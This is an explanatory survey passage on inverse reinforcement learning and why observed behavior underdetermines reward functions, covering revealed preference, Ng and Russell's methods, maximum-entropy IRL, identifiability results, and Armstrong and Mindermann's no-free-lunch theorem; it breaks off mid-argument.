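# Inferring preferences from behavior: inverse reinforcement learning and the identifiability problem

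## From observed choices to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, and learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score well. IRL reverses this process by starting with the behavior of an agent, such as a driver, a shopper or an animal, and seeking a reward function that accounts for it. In this section, the demonstrator is the agent being observed, and the learner is the system that draws the inference.

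A commuter who takes the bus when she could have walked presumably preferred the bus, but she may also have acted from habit or not noticed that the rain had stopped. Inferring what people want from what they choose therefore requires an assumption that connects the two. The simplest is that people choose the best option available to them. Economists worked out the consequences of this assumption for shopping about sixty years before computer scientists applied it to longer courses of action.

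### Revealed preference

In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled that utility theory before the mid-1930s had come close to being circular. Economists held that people maximize their utility. When asked what utility was, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so gave them the most satisfaction. No purchase could contradict this theory. Samuelson wanted refutable hypotheses about prices and quantities, so he proposed the theory of revealed preference. Under this theory, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more shows that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, she likes the first better, since she could have bought the other and had money left for more.

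Two purchases can contradict the idea that a shopper maximizes a utility function, though a single purchase cannot. Suppose apples cost 2 and oranges cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 1 orange. On a later day apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, and she buys 1 apple and 4 oranges. She spends 9 each time. On the first day she could have bought the orange-heavy bundle for 6, so her choice reveals that she prefers the apple-heavy one. On the second day she could have bought the apple-heavy bundle for 6, so her choice reveals the opposite. If her tastes stayed the same and she always likes having more, no utility function can account for both purchases.

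The general form of this test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids any chain of revealed preferences that leads from a bundle back to itself and has at least one strict link. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase in a finite set if and only if the set contains no such cycle. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves this by constructing the function. For each purchase $t$ of bundle $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, the proof finds a number $u_t$ and a positive weight $\lambda_t$ such that $u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$ for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$. The utility of any bundle $x$ is then the smallest value of $u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$ over all purchases $t$.

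Usually, many different utility functions fit the same choices. If the shopper had bought 1 apple and 7 oranges on the first day, and 7 apples and 1 orange on the second, she would again have spent 9 each day, but the other bundle would have cost 15, which was over her budget. Her choices would pass the test, but we couldn't tell from them which bundle she prefers, because some of the utility functions that fit rank the first bundle higher and others rank the second higher.

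The test also has to assume that more is better, not just that people maximize. Without that premise, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any purchases can be explained by a constant utility function, under which the shopper is indifferent between all bundles. Even with the premise, the test can be weak. If the shopper had divided her money at random on each of the two days, with every division equally likely, she would have failed only one time in nine. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of purchases and as long as relative prices keep varying, the share of possible behavior that fails GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. In the paper's two-budget illustration, about 82 percent of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95 percent with three. To fail, a shopper has to tilt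 her spending toward particular goods, and with many goods, nearly all the ways of dividing a budget spread it too thinly for that. Passing the test on a short run of supermarket data can therefore be poor evidence that the shopper maximizes anything.

### Choices that lead to further choices

This theory treats a shopping trip as a self-contained choice. But in driving, foraging or chess, each action changes which options come next, so a sensible agent may accept something bad now to get something better later. The standard model of such behavior is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in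 every state. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total reward from following it from there on, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

A cat lives in a house with two rooms, a hall and a kitchen. Every minute it can move to the other room or stay where it is, and it always ends up in the room it chooses. A minute in the kitchen gives a reward of 1, a minute in the hall gives 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. If the cat always chooses the kitchen and starts there, it collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If it starts in the hall, it gets nothing for the first minute, so the value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Always choosing the hall has a value of 1 from the kitchen and 0 from the hall. Always choosing the kitchen is the best possible policy.

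A reinforcement learning program has to find a policy from given rewards, whereas an observer in IRL has to find the rewards from behavior, such as the cat going to the kitchen and staying there. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the problem in this form in a three-page abstract (Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*). According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Rudolf Kalman had posed an earlier version in control engineering in 1964, the inverse problem for optimal control, and solved it for systems with a single input.

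The work had a scientific motive and a practical one. The reward functions of people and animals cannot be observed directly, as an entry on the forum LessWrong explains, but IRL might reconstruct them from behavior. IRL could also let a machine learn a task from an expert. Nobody knows how to write down a full reward function for driving, including exactly how much weight to give a pedestrian relative to a stop sign, but recordings of competent drivers are easy to get. A learner could instead copy the expert's actions without inferring their purpose, but the copied policy would be tied to the conditions in which the expert acted. A learner that has the reward function can work out a new policy when the road changes.

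### The condition for optimality and the reward of zero

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gave the first full treatment of the problem for MDPs. It starts with the easiest case, in which there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator is perfectly rational, and the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy and all the transition probabilities. The task is then to find which rewards would make that policy optimal.

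Label the actions so that the one the demonstrator takes is $a_1$ in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $R$ is the list of rewards, one for each state. Each row of the table $P_{a_1}$ gives the probabilities of where $a_1$ leads from one state, and $P_a$ is the same table for $a$. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inequality must hold in every row. The factor $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$ equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, which adds up the demonstrator's expected visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplied by $R$, it gives the value of each state to an agent that always takes $a_1$. The difference $P_{a_1} - P_a$ compares where the agent lands, on average, if it takes $a_1$ now with where it lands if it tries $a$ once and then goes back to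 $a_1$. The condition is that no such deviation increases the agent's expected discounted reward. This is enough to make always taking $a_1$ optimal, because in an MDP a policy that no one-step deviation can improve is optimal. That fact follows from Bellman's equation, and Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the result from it in a few lines.

For the cat that always heads for the kitchen, the matrices reduce to the single requirement that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the hall's. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall satisfy this, as do 100 and 0, −2 and −3 (where the cat dislikes both rooms), and 0 for both.

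The last of these is the serious problem. If $R = 0$, the left side of the condition is zero whatever the transition probabilities, so the inequality holds and every policy is optimal in every MDP. Any constant reward has the same effect, because the agent receives the same reward wherever it goes. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) sorts IRL problems by their geometry and describes one class in which no nonzero reward makes the observed policy optimal. When rewards are assigned to states, that class is empty, because a nonzero constant always works. But sometimes only constant rewards work. For example, suppose a cat stays in whichever room it is in. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if the kitchen's reward is at least as high as the hall's, and staying in the hall requires the reverse, so the two rewards must be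 equal.

A learner that allows every reward therefore cannot detect that the demonstrator is irrational. The shopper choosing apples and oranges could fail her test only because economists had ruled out indifference by assuming that more is better. There is no equally natural assumption about states of the world in general. Forbidding constant rewards would make the cat that stays put count as irrational, when it may simply dislike walking. If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, the ban doesn't rule out any policy, because a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does in each state and 0 for anything else is not constant and makes the demonstrator's policy strictly the best.

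### Picking one reward out of many

Ng and Russell saw this clearly and called it degeneracy. They proposed to choose among the rewards that satisfy the condition by two further criteria. The first favors rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible, summed over all states. The second penalizes large rewards. Writing $F_a$ for the matrix $(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$, the learner maximizes

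$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} (F_a R)(s)\ -\ \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the optimality condition and to a cap, $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$, without which the margin could grow forever. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Penalizing the sum of absolute values tends to leave most states with a reward of exactly zero, and the intuition behind it, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is that smaller rewards make for a simpler explanation.

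The cat example shows how much of the answer comes from these criteria. The margin is the kitchen's reward minus the hall's, counted once for each of the two states. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the solution gives the kitchen the highest reward the cap allows and the hall the lowest. If $\lambda$ is above 2, both rewards are zero. The cat's behavior, which was the same in both cases, established only that the kitchen is no worse than the hall. The researcher's choices of $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ determined the rest.

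There is also no reason why a demonstrator's true reward should make the runner-up action look as bad as possible, since people often choose between options that are nearly equally good. Komanduru and Honorio describe the criteria as choices that Ng and Russell made to give the program a unique solution. They propose requiring every margin to be at least 1 and, among the rewards that satisfy this, taking one with the smallest total size. This excludes the zero reward. If the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, on the order of $n^2 \log(nk)$ samples are enough for $n$ states and $k$ actions, provided that some reward makes the observed policy strictly best by a fixed margin. But this guarantees only that the observed policy will be optimal for the reward the learner finds, not that the learner will find the demonstrator's own reward. In the cat example, the new problem can't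 distinguish a cat that enjoys the kitchen (kitchen 1, hall 0) from one that is escaping the hall (kitchen 0, hall −1), because both rewards solve it.

Ng and Russell tested their methods on small problems whose true reward they had set. One was a gridworld, where an agent moves one square at a time and only a single square has a reward. As they raised the penalty, the recovered reward became simpler, and with a suitable setting it came close to the true one. Another was the mountain car, a standard exercise where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The car's position and speed vary continuously, so a table with one reward per state is impossible. They instead wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state and solved for the weights. These tests show that the methods run and can give sensible answers, but they are weak evidence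 that the criteria identify true rewards, because a reward in a single square is the kind the penalty favors.

A third algorithm uses a finite set of recorded trajectories and doesn't require the learner to know the whole policy. It finds weights under which the demonstrator's trajectories score higher than those of every policy tried so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats. Ng and Russell still assumed that the demonstrator was optimal, and they named imperfect demonstrators as an important problem for later work.

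### The same problem in economics

Economists had meanwhile reached the sequential problem independently. In 1987 John Rust published a model of how a bus company's maintenance manager decides when to replace an engine, and founded much of the field now called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show how similar the mathematics is.

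Rust's starting point was a difficulty that Ng and Russell's first algorithms set aside. In an MDP the best policy generally prescribes one action in each state, yet real people in what looks like the same state do different things. A single such observation would refute the model. Rust's way out was to assume that the decision maker sees something the observer does not: a random shock added to the reward of each action, fresh every period. The manager always does what is best given the shocks, and only to the outsider does the choice look random. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

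$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, leaving out the current shock, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the shocks. To estimate the reward, the economist guesses its parameters, solves the MDP, computes how probable the observed choices would be, and adjusts the guess until that probability is as high as possible.

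Machine-learning researchers later derived the same formula through maximum-entropy IRL, which in effect rewards the agent for behaving randomly. Rawat and Rust doubt that this describes people, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. But the two explanations fit the same data equally well, so researchers cannot use the data to choose between them.

Variation in behavior shows how strong a preference is, assuming the shocks have the form Rust gave them. If a cat always goes to the kitchen, we learn only that it does not prefer the hall. If it goes to the kitchen nine times in ten, the formula gives a difference between the two actions of $\sigma \log 9$, or about $2.2\sigma$. If the reward depends only on the room, the kitchen must then be worth about $2.4\sigma$ more per minute than the hall.

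Choice probabilities do not remove the ambiguity. The logarithm of a ratio of choice probabilities gives the difference between two actions' values, but not the values themselves. Rawat and Rust note that, with $\sigma = 1$, we can always fit the behavior by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. This reproduces any behavior in which every action has some chance of being taken, but does not explain it. Economists get a definite answer by adding restrictions. They may assume that the reward has a known formula with a few unknown parameters, or that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in advance in every state. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption far from innocuous, because a model built on a false one can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

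How much such an error matters depends on what the reward is for. IRL researchers mostly want to train an agent. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. A route planner can succeed without capturing the true reasons behind drivers' choices, as long as people like the routes. Economists mostly want to predict how a change in government policy will affect people's behavior and welfare. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom varied the tax, so past data contain little direct evidence of what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behavior under the existing tax and simulated the alternatives. They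 found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions. But nobody has observed Danish consumers under those taxes, and two rewards that fit their current behavior equally well can give different forecasts of the effects.

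## What can be recovered if the agent is assumed rational

The goal of observing a skilled driver may be to drive as well as she does or to infer what she cares about. The first goal is much easier because a learner can match her performance without identifying her actual reward among the many that fit her behavior, including a reward of zero everywhere.

### Performing as well as the demonstrator

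Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In driving, the list $\phi(s)$ might record whether the car has just hit another and which lane it is in. The learner knows the features but not the weights $w$. The feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted totals of the features that it produces on average:

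$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\ \Big|\ \pi\Big].$$

The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are. The cat that starts in the kitchen and always stays there has a discounted total of 10 minutes in the kitchen. A robot with the same total earns the same value under the cat's reward, whether the cat likes or dislikes the kitchen.

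A near match is nearly as good. Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the learner's policy $\tilde\pi$ comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \ \le\ \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

This argument does not require the demonstrator to be optimal. It also works for a bad driver, though the copy will drive about as badly.

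To find such a policy, the learner estimates $\mu_E$ from recorded trajectories and then builds a list of policies one at a time, much as Ng and Russell's algorithm for such data does. In each round, it chooses weights with $\|w\|_2 \le 1$ that make the demonstrator outscore every policy on the list by the widest possible margin. These weights are in effect a guess at a reward that would explain why the demonstrator is still ahead. The learner then finds a policy that does well by that reward and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is at most $\varepsilon$.

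When the loop stops, some mixture of the policies on the list matches the demonstrator, even if no single policy does. To follow the mixture, the learner picks one policy at random, with suitable probabilities, before starting and sticks to it. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with $k$ features, the loop ends within on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ rounds. The number of demonstrations that is enough grows like $k \log k$ and doesn't depend on the number of states.

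They first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. About one block in ten had a positive reward, and 30 percent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The method came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in squares it had seen demonstrated, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed far more of them. The test favored the method, since the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features the method had been given.

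In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, which included avoiding collisions, hitting as many cars as possible, and staying in the middle lane while ignoring other cars. The learner reproduced all five styles. For example, in the style that aimed to hit cars, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy.

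The recovered reward weights were less reliable than the learned driving. For the middle-lane style, the learned policy always stayed in the middle lane, as the demonstrator had. But the weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, though the style favored neither. The weight on collisions was slightly positive, even though the demonstrator was ignoring the other cars rather than trying to hit them. These results are consistent with the theory, which does not guarantee that the weights will be correct. Abbeel and Ng state in their abstract that "we may never recover the expert's reward function".

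### Allowing for mistakes

The mixtures are awkward in this method because many different ones have the same feature expectations. A learner could match a steady driver, on average, by being reckless on some trips and timid on others. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) replaced the mixture with a single probability distribution over paths that must match the demonstrator's average feature counts $\tilde f$. Among the distributions that do, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability most evenly. Any other choice would favor some paths without a basis in the feature counts.

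The form of the distribution follows from a short calculation. Let $f_\zeta$ be the feature counts along a path $\zeta$. The learner maximizes $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \log P(\zeta)$ subject to $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and to the probabilities summing to 1. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the feature constraints, setting the derivative for each path to zero makes $\log P(\zeta)$ equal to $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ plus a constant, so

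$$P(\zeta) \propto \exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta).$$

The multipliers serve as reward weights, and $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. This is a version of Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent is exponentially more likely to choose better options, so that its mistakes are random noise.

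To fit the weights, the learner climbs the gradient of the log-likelihood of the observed paths, which is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta .$$

If drivers use highways more than the current weights predict, the weight on highways goes up. When the likelihood is at its maximum, the predicted and observed feature counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here too.

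The probability of each path depends on whether the noise applies to whole paths or to single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first street. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. Some earlier models apply the exponential rule at each junction, using the value of the best route onward, so they give the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, only because of where the roads fork.

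The path formula also has a problem when the outcomes of actions are random. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes a world where every action leads to a completely random state and one state has a higher reward than the rest. The formula makes paths through that state far more likely, even though the agent can't influence where it goes. Ziebart and colleagues had offered the formula for random transitions only as an approximation. The usual remedy is to count only the randomness in the agent's choices, not the randomness of the world. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives this approach in full.

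Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on taxi routes in Pittsburgh, a nearly deterministic setting. They used GPS records from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modeled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. The reward depended on 22 features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 routes from their starts and destinations. The predicted routes shared 78.79 percent of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72.38 percent for a model that always chose the fastest route and 77.30 percent for the junction-by-junction model. The learned reward therefore predicted routes somewhat better than speed alone, but most of the match came from facts that any sensible route planner would use.

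In 2024, Barnes and colleagues described a Google Maps system that applied IRL on a far larger scale. Any other reward that led to the same routes would have performed equally well, so the system's better routes don't show that it found the travelers' true reward.

### How different the remaining rewards can be

Suppose the learner does want the demonstrator's reward, and give it ideal conditions. It knows the exact probability of every action in every state, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise level $\sigma$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are still possible for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They are exactly those of the form

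$$R(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s, a],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $v$ can be any list of numbers, one per state. Setting $v$ to zero gives the reward from the previous section that fits any behavior without explaining it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities in each state have to sum to 1, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent facts. That leaves $n$ numbers free. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002.

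Potential shaping converts one of these rewards into another. It assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{now})$ to the reward at each step. Along any path, the agent gains a state's discounted potential on entering it and loses the same amount one step later, so only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which the agent can't change. Every action in a given state therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same.

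Take two states, A and B, in which the agent can stay or move to the other state, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The true reward $R$ is 1 for moving from A to B and for staying in B. Set $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 4$, and call the shaped reward $R'$.

| | $R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A | 1 | 3 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 |
| Move from B | 0 | −4 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, but the rewards describe very different preferences. An agent with reward $R$ likes being in B. An agent with reward $R'$ greatly enjoys leaving A, dislikes being in B, and stays there only because leaving is even more unpleasant.

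Now suppose that moving from A stops working and leaves the agent in A. Under $R$, an agent in B should still stay, because staying is worth 2 and leaving is worth only 1. Under $R'$, it should leave. Staying for good is worth −2, while leaving gives a reward of −4 and then 3 for every attempt to move from A, for a total of −1. The 3 includes a bonus for reaching B, and a learner that stores one number for each state and action keeps counting that bonus even when the agent no longer gets there. The learner can't remove the bonus because it can't tell from the old behavior how much of the 3 is bonus.

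*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, as long as the environment stays the same, every reward compatible with the behavior gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so policies can be compared without knowing the exact reward. The exact reward is needed only to predict behavior under new transitions or a new discount factor, or to interpret the reward itself. However, Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about changed environments are also the same for every compatible reward.

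More demonstrations of the same kind do not help a learner choose among the rewards compatible with the behavior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the reward is linear in known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. But this error measure ignores any change to the weights that leaves behavior unchanged, so the result shows only that a learner can quickly find the set of compatible rewards.

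### Observations that narrow the set

A learner can find out more about the reward by observing the demonstrator in a different environment. In the two-state example, seeing what the agent does in B when it can no longer leave A would distinguish $R$ from $R'$. Changing the agent's discount factor would too. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with reward $R$ still goes to B and stays, but an agent with $R'$ goes to A and stays, because the reward for leaving A no longer makes up for what follows.

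Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a learner observes behavior driven by the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors that differ in their effects, then either no reward fits both sets of behavior or the reward is unique up to an added constant. If no reward fits, the learner can tell that its model of the demonstrator is wrong, which it couldn't discover from a single environment because some reward always fits the behavior there.

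The theorem assumes that the reward and the noise level are the same in both settings. This assumption can fail if, for example, a person's tastes change after moving to a new city. Similarly, a learner that compares patient people with impatient ones has to assume that they want the same things. The environments also have to differ enough, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the inferred reward.

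A known deadline can supply similar information. At the last step, the agent has no future choices to weigh, so its choices depend only on the immediate reward and the known value of the final state. Its earlier choices show how it trades immediate rewards against later ones. Kim and colleagues proved that this can determine the reward up to a constant when transitions are deterministic and the possible paths are varied enough, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions.

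Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The data can contradict this assumption, because many patterns of behavior do not fit any such reward. When one does fit, it may still not be unique. Suppose day and night states alternate whatever the agent does. Adding $c$ to the reward of all day states and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of all night states then does not change the agent's choices. Adversarial IRL, which trains one neural network to imitate the demonstrator and a second, opposing network to tell the two apart, relies on this kind of assumption. Kang shows that it recovers a reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and the training reaches an exact equilibrium.

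### Conventions that pick one reward

An analyst can also get a unique reward by imposing a convention. Economists usually fix the reward of an anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes this to fixing any weighted average of the rewards in each state, for example by making them sum to zero. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose a reward by a least-squares criterion. They state that this selects a "canonical representative" of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity.

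Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behavior the model can fit. Rawat and Rust consider it far from innocuous. The two-state example shows why both are right. If the analyst sets the reward for staying to zero in both states, the only compatible reward gives 2 for moving from A and −2 for moving from B. When the move out of A fails, this reward predicts that an agent in B will be indifferent between staying and leaving. If the analyst instead sets the reward for moving to zero, staying is worth −2/3 in A and 2/3 in B, which predicts that the agent will stay. Both rewards fit the original behavior perfectly, so the forecasts differ only because of which action the analyst sets to zero.

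The same equation can express either a convention or a fact. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. If the analyst knows from invoices what a replacement costs, and the manager cares about that cost, fixing its reward adds information, whereas setting the reward of doing nothing to zero for convenience does not. The 2025 paper on classification and regressions gives a similar example from medicine, where records of how patients fared under standard care could supply the average reward in each state. Those records would be new evidence, provided the outcomes measure what the doctors were trying to achieve.

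### Strength of preference and noise

So far the noise level $\sigma$ has been known, but in practice the learner usually has to assume it. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on values divided by $\sigma$, so if every reward and $\sigma$ double, the behavior stays the same in every environment and at every discount factor. The cat that went to the kitchen nine times in ten valued it at about $2.4\sigma$ more per minute than the hall. Without knowing $\sigma$, the learner can't tell whether the cat has a mild preference and little noise in its choices or a stronger preference and more noise.

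Cao and colleagues take the noise level as given, and many other papers set it to 1. For perfectly rational demonstrators, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, since doubling all rewards never changes which policy is best. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that a learner who can observe such a demonstrator in suitably chosen environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. Observing more environments can't determine the scale or the constant.

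The remaining ambiguity about scale is harmless for training an agent, because the best policy is the same at any scale. It matters when comparing how much two people care about the same thing, or when predicting what a person would do if they had more time to think and so chose less noisily. Once the other ambiguities are gone, a single known difference in reward, such as a toll in dollars, would fix the scale. Without one, inferring preferences requires an assumption about how much of a person's inconsistency comes from weak preferences and how much comes from error.

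## Why behavior alone cannot separate rationality from reward

The demonstrators so far have been perfectly rational or have made only random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long their work will take or giving in to temptation. Suppose Ann eats a slice of cake every time a colleague offers her one, but always tells her friends that she wants to eat less cake. She may mean it and lack willpower, or she may love cake and say what sounds respectable. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that no amount of observed behavior can settle such questions unless the learner also assumes something about how people choose.

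### Every reward fits every policy

Their model of a person combines a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a weak-willed one returns a policy of eating cake even when the reward function favors abstaining. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

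Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by giving the learner the environment and the person's entire policy, which is enough to predict everything she does. Ann's policy, for example, is to eat cake when her colleague offers it and to say "less" when friends ask. The learner only has to split this policy into a planner and a reward.

The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward. With this planner, Ann eats the cake whether she loves it, hates it or doesn't care.

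This planner is absurd, because a person who had it would keep behaving the same way however much her desires changed. But the observations can't rule it out, because Ann has only one reward function and nobody sees what her planner would do with another.

Observing Ann in more environments doesn't help either. A second environment could single out the reward of a Boltzmann-rational agent because the researchers assumed they knew the planner. If they don't know it, a new environment only adds to the behavior the planner has to reproduce. Suppose Ann's colleague starts charging for the cake. Ann's policy then includes what she does at each price, and a planner that ignores the reward it is given can return that policy too.

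The same problem appears in terms of probability. To learn from Ann's behavior, a learner needs to know how likely that behavior is under each reward:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this is undefined without $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Treating all planners as equally likely doesn't help. If there are finitely many rewards and policies, every policy is then equally likely under every reward, so observing Ann's behavior doesn't change the learner's beliefs about what she wants.

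### The cost of not knowing

Suppose a robot now takes over the office catering and has to decide whether to offer Ann cake. Its regret is the value she loses because the robot follows its policy instead of the best one for her true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take a lower bound on the worst-case regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive a faulty reward signal. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. If any fault is possible, the agent can't learn anything about the true reward from the signal. Ann's planner is like such a fault, because the learner observes only the behavior it produces from her reward, not the reward itself.

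For any policy the robot follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. The proof compares $R$, the reward for which the best and worst policies differ most in value, with its negative, $-R$. If the best and worst policies under $R$ have values $M$ and $m$, and the robot's policy has value $v$, the robot's regret is $M - v$. Under $-R$ every value changes sign, so the best policy is worth $-m$ and the robot's regret is $v - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, the largest possible regret, so at least one is half of that or more. Both rewards fit Ann's behavior, so the robot can't rule out the worse case.

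For example, suppose Ann's reward is 1 if the robot does what she wants and −1 if it doesn't. A robot that always offers cake has a regret of 2 if she wants to avoid it, and a robot that never offers cake has a regret of 2 if she wants it. A robot that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less. But this bound concerns only the worst case and doesn't show that the two cases are equally likely, so a robot with good reason to favor one can expect to do better.

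### Why simplicity does not settle it

Results like these, known as No Free Lunch theorems, are common when every hypothesis is allowed. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief. To make the rule exact, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the weight of an explanation. We might hope that a sensible account of Ann would then beat the absurd ones. But they construct three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, directly from the policy:

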